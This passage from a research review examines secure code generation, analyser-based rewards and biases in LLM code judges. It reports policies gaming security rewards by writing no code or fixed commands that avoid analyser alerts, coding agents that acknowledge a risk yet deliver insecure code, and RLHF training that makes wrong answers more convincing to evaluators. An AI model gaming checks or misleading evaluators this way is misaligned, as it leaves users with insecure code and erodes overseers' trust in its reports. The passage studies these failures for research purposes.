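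Sijwali and Saha's training experiment is a pilot study with 20 test prompts per model. The best version produced valid syntax for 60% of the prompts and passed at least one test on one prompt. The model before reinforcement learning produced valid syntax for 45% and passed no tests. Two other versions trained with reinforcement learning produced valid syntax less often than the starting model. Bandit flagged nothing in any program from any model, including the starting model. The tasks were competition puzzles that rarely call for risky code, so the security part of the reward was the same for every program. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge this and call for a larger evaluation with more analysers.

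In PurpCode, a much larger attempt, Liu, Diwan and colleagues first trained a policy to reason through written security rules before answering, then used reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts. CodeGuru scans code for vulnerabilities, unit tests check whether ordinary programs work, and an LLM judge looks for help with attacks or needless refusals. An answer gets full reward only if it passes every check that applies to its prompt.

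At first, the policy learned that writing no code always counted as secure. The researchers then changed the reward for the security tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for vulnerable code. They rewarded refusals because some requests are malicious. But if the policy's code for a task would be secure less than 80% of the time, refusing still gives a higher average reward. The checks for needless refusals on other prompts seem to counteract this. The policy answered 97.3% of 589 harmless coding requests with code that CodeGuru accepted, up from 83.9%.

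The next table compares PurpCode with two earlier methods, all applied to the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first two columns give the share of answers in which an analyser found no flaw. The third counts only programs that pass CWEval's tests of both function and security, and the last gives the share of ordinary programming problems solved.

| Policy | CodeLMSec (CodeQL) | CyberSecEval (CodeGuru) | CWEval, Python only | HumanEval+ |
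|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.6% | 64.9% | 48.0% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 97.9% | 74.4% | 20.0% | 48.8% |
| ProSec | 52.1% | 75.5% | 56.0% | 82.3% |
| PurpCode | 98.4% | 76.6% | 52.0% | 82.4% |

PurpCode's near-perfect score on CodeLMSec is encouraging because it trained with CodeGuru, while CodeQL did the grading, so the policy had not merely learned to satisfy one company's rules. But SafeCoder did almost as well on the same benchmark while its CWEval score fell by more than half. PurpCode's own CWEval score rose by four percentage points. The reported CWEval scores are all multiples of four, which would fit a set of 25 tasks. If so, PurpCode improved on CWEval by a single task. A set this small could easily miss a real gain, but the result doesn't support the high CodeLMSec score.

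### Using an analyser to label training data

Analysers can also supply the labels for preference training. In *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes coding requests likely to lead to a particular CWE type. The policy answers them, and an analyser identifies the vulnerable programs. The policy then uses the analyser's report to repair its code. If the analyser finds no vulnerabilities in the repaired version, it is paired with the original as the preferred answer.

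A policy trained only on these pairs might add security measures everywhere, even to a program that just prints text on the programmer's screen. ProSec therefore also includes pairs for ordinary requests, in which the plain answer is preferred to the repaired code.

ProSec lowered the average share of vulnerable programs on 694 test requests from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama 7B. Training the same models on SafeCoder's data lowered it only to 44.7% and 40.3%. With ProSec, both models' average scores on ordinary programming tasks rose slightly. Wu and colleagues, who built SecCoderX, found a large loss of functionality when they applied ProSec to a different model, so its side effects may depend on the model or the training settings. The security results also rely on an analyser both to label the training pairs and to grade the trained models.

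*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to train a model that scores each step of a program, taking into account the steps before it. Steps are roughly the blocks of code between blank lines. Some labels come from analysers and specialists. Others come from comparing a vulnerable program with its repaired version, where the steps that the repair changed count as vulnerable and the rest as secure.

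Each step's score r is the model's probability that the step is safe minus its probability that it is vulnerable, so it runs from −1 to 1. To score a whole program, Yu and colleagues take a weighted average:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/τ)

Low scores get larger weights, and the setting τ controls how much larger. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6, and τ is 1. The weights are about 0.15, 0.17 and 0.68, and the program scores −0.14. A plain average would give 0.37, because the two harmless steps would outweigh the dangerous one.

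Yu and colleagues used the model to choose among 20 candidate answers, but did not train a policy with it. On CWEval's 119 tasks, the share of chosen programs that worked and were secure rose from 32.7% to 42.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 41.6% to 54.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. A general reward model with no security training reached 38.7% and 47.9%, so about half of each improvement came from choosing better code in general. The security model beat the general one by five tasks with the smaller policy and eight with the larger.

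This method gives up some of the independence that makes tools attractive. When a model predicts what an analyser or a specialist would find, its score is again an estimate, and a policy trained on it could exploit its errors. SecCodePRM's accuracy also varies with the data. It classified both versions correctly in 93.7% of the pairs from PrimeVul, the collection of real vulnerabilities on which SecCoderX's detector did poorly. On selected flaw types from SVEN, a smaller, human-labelled collection, it was only 72% accurate. Yu and colleagues had trained it on other examples from both collections, and they say its performance on new kinds of attack is uncertain.

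### Satisfying the analyser without becoming safer

An analyser catches and misses the same kinds of flaw every time. Running it more often doesn't reveal the ones it misses, just as collecting more labels doesn't correct an error that all raters share. Training adds to the problem because the policy generates many versions of a program and the reward favours those that raise no alert. In the redirect task, moving "example.com" into a variable earns the same reward as fixing the check.

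Xu and colleagues give an example of this that involves no disguise. A user asks for a Python program that lists the files in a directory. The vulnerable answer passes the user's text to the shell, as the vulnerable process lookup in CodePrefBench did. Instead of fixing this, a policy may write a program that runs one fixed example command. The analyser reports nothing, since no user input reaches the shell. But the program doesn't do what the user asked, and writing it gives the policy no practice in handling input safely.

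This is why ProSec builds its preferred answers by repairing vulnerable code instead of accepting any answer that raises no alert. Reinforcement learning has no such safeguard unless the reward also checks that the code works. When Xu and colleagues trained with a tenth of the available ordinary pairs in ProSec's data instead of seven-tenths, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 25.6% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary programming tasks solved also fell, from 45.1% to 15.3%. Judged by the analyser alone, the model trained with a tenth of the pairs was the best.

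*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that such results are common. It re-tested three methods on 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability. The methods were SafeCoder; SVEN, which steers a model towards secure code with a learned prefix; and PromSec, which revises the request until an analyser finds no problems or the method reaches a limit on attempts. To count as secure and working, a program had to pass checks by CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o acting as a judge, as well as tests of function and security.

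Tessa and colleagues report that static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the programs rated "secure" did not work. If the factor compares the number of programs rated secure with the number that passed every check, broken code explains only part of the gap. Even at the 60% failure rate, removing the broken programs would reduce the number rated secure by a factor of only 2.5. The rest of the gap must come from programs that worked but failed another check.

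Requiring every check to agree may make the methods look worse than they are. If each of four checks independently rejected one good program in ten, only 66% of good programs would pass all four. GPT-4o's opinion is also one of the four checks, so the re-test still relies partly on judgement.

The researchers then changed the comments around the code, for example by rephrasing instructions as a beginner's questions or by replacing "validate inputs" with "disable input validation". The share of programs that were both secure and working fell to between 3% and 17%. Writing unsafe code when told to disable a safeguard is arguably following instructions, but a beginner's phrasing shouldn't make code less secure.

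SVEN and SafeCoder learned from examples of vulnerable and repaired code, not from an analyser's reward. The re-test therefore shows that analysers measure success poorly, but not how much a policy would learn to exploit one. PurpCode's early tendency to write no code is more direct evidence that a policy can learn to do this.

### Several checks, and tests kept out of training

Defenders of the view can accept all of this and answer that the problem is relying on a single analyser. If two analysers each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of flaws escape both. Analysers that look for the same familiar patterns will together miss more than 9%, so a second analyser adds less than a test that runs the program. Combining an analyser with functional tests also removes the reward for empty programs and fixed example commands, as long as both are applied to the same answer.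 PurpCode's training mostly applied them to different prompts.

Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them only to measure the result. Liu, Diwan and colleagues did this with CWEval, screening their training prompts for overlap with it, and the CWEval results cast doubt on the analyser's near-perfect score. On CodeLMSec alone, PurpCode and SafeCoder would have looked about equally secure. A held-back test can reveal that the training signal has gone wrong, but it doesn't provide a better signal, and it loses its value if developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes.

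The main obstacle is a shortage of tests. CWEval has 119 tasks, while PurpCode's reinforcement learning used about 78,000 prompts on code security alone. Peng and colleagues suggest that some of the work could be automated. Language models could write large numbers of attack tests, each checked against a secure and a vulnerable solution, although a model won't write a test for a flaw it can't identify. Specialists could then review a sample of the programs that passed every test and write new tests for any flaws they found.

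Checks are also useful after training. Xu and colleagues had Phi-3-mini revise its answers whenever an analyser found a flaw. With up to five revisions, 26.3% of programs remained vulnerable, about the same as the 25.0% after ProSec training. With up to ten, 19.4% did. Revision makes each answer slower and misses any flaw the analyser misses, but it doesn't change the policy, so the policy can't learn to avoid alerts.

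Some flaws need a human decision before any tool can look for them. A test for the invoice page is easy to write, since it only has to log in as one customer and request another's invoice, but someone first has to decide that invoices are private. This narrows the disagreement with the other views, because a person with the right knowledge still has to recognize the harm. However, they only have to do so once, when writing the test, instead of in every comparison.

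Dual-use content is harder to check, because a test has no faulty behaviour to trigger. Even PurpCode uses an LLM judge with written criteria to decide whether an answer helps an attacker. Checks on code security don't measure this, and optimizing for them can have side effects. Before any security training, the judge rated 99.1% of the Qwen model's answers to 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks as safe. This fell to 82.5% after ProSec, even though ProSec had made the model's code more secure on all three benchmarks in the table.

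## Whether judges miss the flaw or see it and score something else

If an LLM judge gives the vulnerable lookup function the same score as the safe one, it may have missed the SQL injection, or it may have detected it but given it little weight beside qualities such as layout and completeness. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, but they need different remedies. Telling the judge to score security will not help if it lacks the knowledge to detect the flaw. If it can detect the flaw, the problem is what the developer asked it to score, and changing that request may be enough.

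A judge can also know about security flaws but not check for them, because the request doesn't mention security. In Braz and colleagues' 2021 experiment, thirteen of the code reviewers did not use what they knew until a warning made them look again. Naming security as a criterion should help such a judge too.

Security accuracy alone cannot separate these cases. Let d be the probability that a judge notices the flaw, w the points it deducts when it does, and s the points that the vulnerable version gains by looking better. On average, the secure version leads by

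lead = d × w − s

If s is zero, a judge that notices 90% of flaws and deducts half a point each time produces a lead of 0.45. So does a judge that notices 30% and deducts one and a half points. If both are told to score only security, and each then deducts three points for a flaw it notices, the leads become 2.7 and 0.9, but the second judge still misses the flaw in 70% of cases.

In earlier results, leaving out the criterion hurt CodeFavor's models much more than it hurt Themis-RM. Neither result shows whether a judge that ranks vulnerable code too highly has detected the flaw.

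### Models often flag the flaws in their own code

One way to test for knowledge is to show a model a flawed program that it wrote itself. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, had five language models write programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks, 250 programs in all. Many of the flaws come from a line like this one in C, which reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each:

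```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If n is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes. A 32-bit number can't hold a value that large, so the result wraps round to 4. The program reserves room for one number and then writes more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

Blain and Noiseux used Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to find such an input for 90 of the programs. They then asked each model to review its own programs for vulnerabilities. One review timed out, and the models flagged 70 of the other 89, or 79%. GPT-4o flagged the smallest share, 12 of 18, and Mistral Large the largest, 17 of 17. CodeQL, the analyser that missed the disguised redirect flaw, found none of the 90.

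Telling the models to write secure code in the first place did much less. The share of programs with a flaw fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250, and memory allocation flaws hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have knowledge of these flaws but don't apply it when writing code.

The experiment supports this only in part. The models reviewed no safe programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score, and Mistral Large may have done that. Blain and Noiseux don't state whether a review had to name the proven flaw or whether reporting a different problem also counted. They also founded the company whose tool supplied the labels.

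The proofs also rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Z3 could give n any value, whether or not an attacker could, and it assumed 32-bit arithmetic, whereas most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits. A model may therefore have been correct to pass one of these programs. But six of the seven flaws that Blain and Noiseux tested did cause a fault when the program ran.

### Agents that name the risk and leave it in

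Stronger evidence comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes an application and an AI agent writes nearly all of the code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) picked 70 vulnerabilities that agents had introduced into real projects. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and had an agent do the same task again, three times under each of eight set-ups. The flaw, or one like it, came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs.

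The researchers then read the records of the agents' work and found that in 90 of the 434 runs, about a fifth, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment. One of the original applications had log-in code with a comment that password verification still had to be added and that the program would just log people in for now. The application went live that way, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

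The other 344 runs don't prove that the agents were unaware of the risk, since an agent can recognise a risk without writing it down. Comparing the set-ups is more informative. The table shows all but the two that changed the model. Its last column covers security rules that users rarely state, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form or checking permissions on the server.

| Change to the short standard prompt | Flaw returned, all 70 targets | Flaw returned, unstated security rules |
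|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 210 (26%) | 16 of 66 (24%) |
| "Ready for production" | 23 of 210 (11%) | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| No change, but security guidance added to the agent | 25 of 210 (12%) | 6 of 66 (9%) |
| "Write well-structured code" | 48 of 210 (23%) | 16 of 66 (24%) |
| "Review your changes" | 50 of 210 (24%) | 16 of 66 (24%) |
| Detailed technical instructions | 96 of 210 (46%) | 24 of 66 (36%) |

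Adding the words "ready for production" to the prompt eliminated three-quarters of the agent's failures to follow unstated rules, even though those words contain no information about security. The agent must already have known most of the rules, although Deng and colleagues class these failures as defects of knowledge. Asking the agent to review its changes, without saying what to look for, did not reduce the failures. If judges behave the same way, they will leave much of what they know about security unused when asked to compare overall quality.

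Detailed technical instructions made the agent write less secure code. The researchers suggest that it followed the specification more literally and used less judgement. A long scoring rubric that omits security could have a similar effect on a judge, but this study tested only agents that write code.

Knowledge still matters up to a point. The standard set-up used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. With the weaker Luna, the flaw came back in 40% of runs. With the stronger Sol, it came back in 26%, which was no better than with Terra.

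These gains from a short phrase are much larger than the four points in Blain and Noiseux's experiment. The flaws differ, since web applications mostly fail by leaving out a familiar check, while many of the C programs needed an unusual calculation before reserving memory. The models also differ, and Blain and Noiseux's include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

Both experiments concern models that write code. A judge reads a finished program instead of producing it piece by piece while trying to complete a task, so it might notice flaws that the same model would introduce when writing. The self-reviews come closest to judging, but their prompts were specifically about vulnerabilities. Neither study had the same models choose the better of two programs overall, as a judge in post-training usually has to do.

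### High detection rates from flagging nearly everything

Similarly, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* that most models identify vulnerable code well but still write it. Their benchmark, CoV-Eval, tests 20 language models on completing programs, repairing them and detecting 18 types of vulnerability. GPT-4o flagged 99.6% of the vulnerable programs, but 27% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable.

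The detection result is much weaker than it looks. The test contained 477 vulnerable programs and only 54 safe ones, and GPT-4o's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 52 of the safe ones as vulnerable. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of flags that are right, was 94.62%. A model that answered "vulnerable" every time would score 94.64%, and two small models, ChatGLM3 6B and Qwen1.5 14B, got that same score. The prompt encouraged this answer by telling the model that it was an experienced vulnerability analyst and that the code might be vulnerable, and by listing the 18 types of vulnerability. When GPT-4o also had to name the type of flaw, it was right in 43% of cases.

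A second experiment is more useful because most of its programs were safe. Each model reviewed the 324 programs it had written for the completion test. Mou and colleagues report accuracy and recall. The recall figures correspond to whole numbers of programs only if recall means the share of safe programs that a model passed as safe, so the counts below assume this definition.

| Model reviewing its own programs | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
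|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 of 81 (81%) | 65 of 243 (27%) |
| GPT-4o | 68 of 88 (77%) | 87 of 236 (37%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 of 84 (61%) | 55 of 240 (23%) |
| InternLM2 7B | 25 of 89 (28%) | 18 of 235 (8%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 of 85 (21%) | 19 of 239 (8%) |

Mou and colleagues credit the last two models with excellent self-detection, citing recall of 92%. If the counts are right, these models missed most of their own flaws and merely passed most of the safe programs. The larger models had some ability to detect the flaws, since they flagged vulnerable programs two or three times as often as safe ones. The table shows that a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, though all five models are old and current ones should do better.

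The labels in this experiment come from another model, VC-Judge, so they contain errors. Mou and colleagues built VC-Judge by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on programs with known flaws, and the judge receives the type of vulnerability to look for. On a set of attempted repairs, it agreed with human experts 78% of the time. The original Llama 3 8B agreed 58% of the time and overestimated the share of secure programs by 32 percentage points. VC-Judge had an advantage because its training data included the vulnerable programs that these repairs started from. Still, the original model's result suggests that a small judge can miss flaws for lack of skill, even when asked about security.

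Llama 3 8B picked the secure program in about 90% of CodePrefBench's pairs. Each pair set a vulnerable program beside its repaired version, and the difference between them pointed to the flaw. A model scoring one program at a time doesn't get that help. A judge may therefore choose correctly between two versions but miss the flaw when it scores the vulnerable one alone.

### Searching for a flaw is a different task from rating an answer

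Models from 2026 can find many real vulnerabilities. Before their replay experiment, Deng and colleagues audited 200 live web applications with two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex. Each agent worked with two sets of security instructions. The agents produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 distinct candidates. Another agent checked whether an outsider's input could reach the weak spot and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the applications.

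The agents also seem to have missed little. They found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. Two outside specialists audited 20 of the real applications without seeing the agents' reports and found nothing the agents had missed. Claude Code had written many of the audited applications, so one of the products that introduced these flaws could also help find them.

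Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain why strong current models miss familiar web flaws. But the agents in these audits were told to find vulnerabilities and had a great deal of time. They used 2.85 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 14 million per application. A judge in post-training, by contrast, reads one or two answers once and gives a verdict.

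A searching agent can also collect evidence that a judge doesn't have. For the invoice page, it can look for the missing check in the project's other files and then try the attack. A judge that sees only that page can suspect a flaw but not confirm it.

False alarms also do less harm in a search than in a judge's score. In the search, later steps removed 44% of the 2,125 distinct candidates before the end, but no later step corrects a judge's score. If the judge deducted points for every suspicion, it would often penalise safe code. Ignoring weak suspicions can therefore make its scores for overall quality more accurate, even though some of those suspicions will be real flaws.

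Finally, an agent searching for a flaw only has to find it, while a judge must also decide how much it matters relative to the answer's other qualities. The audits show that d can be high when an agent is searching, but they don't measure d during ordinary rating, and they don't measure w at all.

### What judges respond to instead

If a judge gives security little weight, other features of the answer must account for the score. Several recent studies have measured the effect of such features by changing how code looks without changing what it does.

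In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed the original comments and asked six LLM judges whether each program was correct. Then they made one superficial change at a time and asked again.

The simplest change was to put the comment "correct code" at the top of the program. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted Python programs as correct before and after this change.

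| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 47.8 → 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 43.2 → 39.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 44.9 → 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% | 32.5 → 41.4 |

Every judge accepted more incorrect programs, by 12 to 25 points, but also more correct ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates changed much less, and for Claude and Llama it widened. The comment made the judges more lenient without making them much worse at telling good code from bad. In the formula, it mostly raised s and had little effect on d. The effect largely cancels out if both answers in a pair carry such a comment, but the comment can decide the result if only the faulty answer has one.

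Claims of expertise had a much smaller effect. A comment implying that an expert had written the code changed the acceptance rate for incorrect Python programs by at most about three percentage points. When a comment presented the author as a beginner, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by five points for correct programs and eight points for incorrect ones.

When Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names with 24 random letters, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude accepted incorrect Python programs 8 to 12 percentage points more often, even though the change makes code harder for people to read. Adding enough functions that the program never uses also raised acceptance. With eight, Gemini accepted 53% of incorrect Python programs instead of 37%, and the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs shrank from 43 points to about 36. The padding seems to have raised the score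 and also made errors somewhat harder to spot.

Having Gemini write test cases before its verdict was a weak remedy. It reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on incorrect programs from 12 points to 7, but it also made Gemini reject many more correct programs.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, the misleading text is part of the program, so a policy could learn to write it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) put misleading text in the judge's instructions. The judge compares two answers to a coding task, each described by a short note. A note may claim that 90% of developers preferred one answer's style, or that one answer is a revision of the other. They tested twelve such cues on three judges, leaving the code unchanged and showing each pair in both orders.

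The cues improved accuracy when they favoured the better answer and sharply reduced it when they favoured the worse one. The GPT-based judge's accuracy fell most when it compared sets of software tests. It dropped from 77.46% to 62.51% after a note described one answer as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia" and the other as plain.

Some of this is reasonable. A note that someone has revised an answer for correctness gives a judge some reason to expect better code, whereas trivia gives it none. If the note is false, the fault lies with whoever wrote it. Zhao and colleagues also had a more basic problem with one small general-purpose model, which gave a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of its inputs.

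In both of these studies, the correct answer is known. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used real developers' choices as the standard. They collected about 500 pairs from each of three settings: code completion in an editor, coding questions in a chat, and edits that a developer had requested. They tested 13 judges, including two small reward models.

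The best judge in each setting matched the developer's choice on 68%, 67% and 56% of pairs, counting only pairs where it chose the same answer in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge on code completion, dropped from 68% to 56% when pairs where it switched answers counted as errors. The reward models score each pair the same way in either order, but they matched developers on only 46% to 61% of pairs. The developers' choices are an uncertain standard, because when other people judged 30 of the pairs in each setting, their majority agreed with the original developer on 83%, 70% and 67%.

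To find out what the judges valued, the researchers listed ways that answers differ, partly by hand and partly with a language model. A model then marked which answer in each pair did better on each item, and a regression estimated how strongly each item influenced the developers and the judges. In code completion, judges put more weight than developers on whether the code fits the required logic and less on whether it is clear and explicit. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they gave too much credit for explanations and too little for details specific to the user's problem.

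Mittal and colleagues grouped the items into 16 broad themes. None is security, and the closest is error handling and robustness. Security may be missing because these answers rarely differed in it, or because neither the people nor the model that drew up the lists noticed when they did. Making judges agree more with developers would not necessarily make them better at catching security flaws, since developers often miss these flaws themselves.

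None of these three studies shows that polish raises the score of vulnerable code specifically. Moon and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues test correctness, and Mittal and colleagues test general preference. The closest result is from CodePrefBench, where restoring ordinary comments changed security accuracy by less than two points, but those judges had a security criterion and the comments made no special claims. Polish could affect security judgments less than correctness judgments, because an unsafe function name stays visible whatever the comments say. It could also affect them more, because a judge rating general quality has less reason to check a claim about security than a claim that the code works.

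### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers would take one vulnerable program, such as the unsafe lookup function, and write several versions that behave identically, including one that is bare, one with tidy documentation, and one with a comment claiming that the query is protected against injection. They would attack each version to confirm that it is still vulnerable. A judge would then score each version on its own, several times and in fresh sessions, with separate scores for general quality and for security alone.

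The repaired function needs the same treatment. Without that comparison, a low security score wouldn't show that the judge had found the flaw, because a judge like GPT-4o in the CoV-Eval test might rate nearly everything as insecure. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three possible judges. Each cell lists the secure function's score first, then the vulnerable one's.

| Judge | General quality, bare | General quality, polished | Security, bare | Security, polished |
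|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge | 6 and 6 | 8 and 8 | 6 and 6 | 8 and 8 |
| Has the knowledge but gives it little weight | 6.5 and 6 | 8.5 and 8 | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 |
| Has the knowledge but believes the comments | 6.5 and 6 | 8 and 8 | 9 and 2 | 9 and 7 |

The judge that lacks the relevant knowledge can't tell the vulnerable function from the secure one under any criterion. The judge that gives security little weight distinguishes them clearly when scoring security, but when scoring general quality it weights polish above security and gives the polished vulnerable function 8 and the bare secure one 6.5. For the judge that relies on the comments, naming security as the criterion works on bare code but mostly fails on polished code. A developer would also have to remove the comments, as Liu and colleagues did for CodePrefBench.

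To show whether a judge detected the flaw while rating general quality or never checked for it, the researchers could add a condition in which the judge lists the problems in each program before giving a general score. The prompt wouldn't mention security. If the judge lists the injection and the score hardly moves, it is giving the flaw too little weight. If it omits the injection but finds it once security is the criterion, it wasn't checking for it. Asking for a list may itself make the judge more careful, so some runs should leave out that request.

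The experiment would need many programs, because the answer probably differs between flaws. A judge may reliably recognize SQL injection and still overlook the multiplication that wraps around. The experiment would also need adjusting for conventional reward models, which output a number and can't list problems. Researchers could ask the security question of the language model the reward model was built from. They could also train a simple classifier on the reward model's internal activity to test whether it still carries information about the flaw. If the classifier can pick out vulnerable programs that the reward doesn't penalize, that information is present, and training on security pairs could teach the reward model to use it in scoring.

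## Whether training on the reward makes hidden flaws more common

A reward that overlooks vulnerabilities might fail to discourage them, so that the trained policy writes vulnerable code about as often as before. Or it might score vulnerable code slightly higher, so that the policy writes it more often as training goes on. These predictions are easy to confuse because both end with insecure programs that score well.

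### What selection does to the vulnerability rate

Suppose a policy answers a request many times and 40% of its answers are vulnerable. If secure and vulnerable answers have the same distribution of scores, 40% of the highest-scoring answers will be vulnerable too, however strictly the developer selects.

Now suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that vulnerable answers average 0.3 points higher. With the secure average set at zero, the odds that an answer with score x is vulnerable equal the original odds multiplied by

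exp(0.3x − 0.045)

where 0.045 is half the square of 0.3. Take a score of 1.9, which is about the average top score among 16 answers. The factor is exp(0.3 × 1.9 − 0.045), or 1.69. The original odds were 40 to 60, or 0.67, so they rise to 1.13, and about 53% of the answers with this score are vulnerable.

| Score of the selected answers | Vulnerable answers average 0.3 higher | No difference | Vulnerable answers average 0.3 lower |
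|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 46% | 40% | 32% |
| 1.9 | 53% | 40% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 61% | 40% | 21% |

The last column shows why a reward that penalizes flaws can help even if it makes many mistakes, as SecCoderX's did. The first column shows that a small bias can do harm. A reward model with this bias would still rank a random secure answer above a random vulnerable one 42% of the time, which could look like guessing in a small test.

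Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so a small difference in score can build up, whereas best-of-n selection can only choose among the answers it is given. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. A score advantage of 0.3 therefore multiplies the odds of a vulnerable answer by exp(0.3/β). If β is 0.2, that factor is about 4.5, and 75% of answers are vulnerable. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

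### Whether vulnerable code scores higher

The 0.3 is an assumption. One reason to expect a similar value is that vulnerable code is often shorter, because it leaves out a check that uninformed raters may see as clutter.

But a reward model that favours longer answers would score the program with the extra check higher. The real raters in Ferrara and colleagues' data preferred longer answers, and Gemini accepted more incorrect programs after Moon and colleagues padded them with unused functions. Most of the existing reward models that Paul and colleagues tested either ranked the secure version higher more than half the time or did about as well as guessing.

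Those pairs differ mainly in the fix, however, while answers sampled during training also differ in other ways. A careless answer may be both wrong and vulnerable, so rewarding correct code would also reduce vulnerabilities. Another answer may skip the security work and use the space for features the user can see, which could raise its score. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by scoring many ordinary answers, testing each for vulnerabilities, and comparing the average scores of answers with and without them. None of the reward-model tests described so far does this, so it is still a hypothesis that vulnerable code scores higher.

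### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a more pessimistic prediction without assuming that the reward favours flaws. In their model, the user cares about several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and all of them draw on limited resources. They prove that if the reward always rises with the attributes it includes, and optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

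If an attribute the reward omits, such as security, is above its minimum, the system can increase the reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources for something the reward counts. The system therefore reaches its final state only when the omitted attribute is at its minimum.

For example, suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between features and security. The value to the user is the hours spent on features multiplied by the hours spent on security, but the reward counts only the hours spent on features.

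| Hours on features | Hours on security | Reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first the reward and the value rise together, so an early check would find nothing wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that optimisation can push the value below any chosen level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, under further conditions on the user's values and the resource limit. Security seems to have a very low minimum, since a program can expose every customer's records.

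The result depends mainly on whether the attributes compete. In the two customer lookup functions they don't, since passing the name as a parameter takes no more code than inserting it into the query. A permission check needs extra lines, so the policy could learn to omit it if the reward favours short answers or there is a strict length limit. The theorem also describes where optimisation ends, and developers normally stop earlier or penalise drift. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, recorded a concern in its summary of the reviews about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

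### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence that this kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes hidden errors worse. The researchers trained policies on imperfect rewards and had people judge answers from before and after training. One policy, built on Llama 2 7B, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other, built on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check people's verdicts.

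For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of such arguments and one on general chat preferences. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python had ten minutes to evaluate each program, and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

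| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more correct. The last column compares wrong answers from before and after training, using only questions that the policy got wrong both times.

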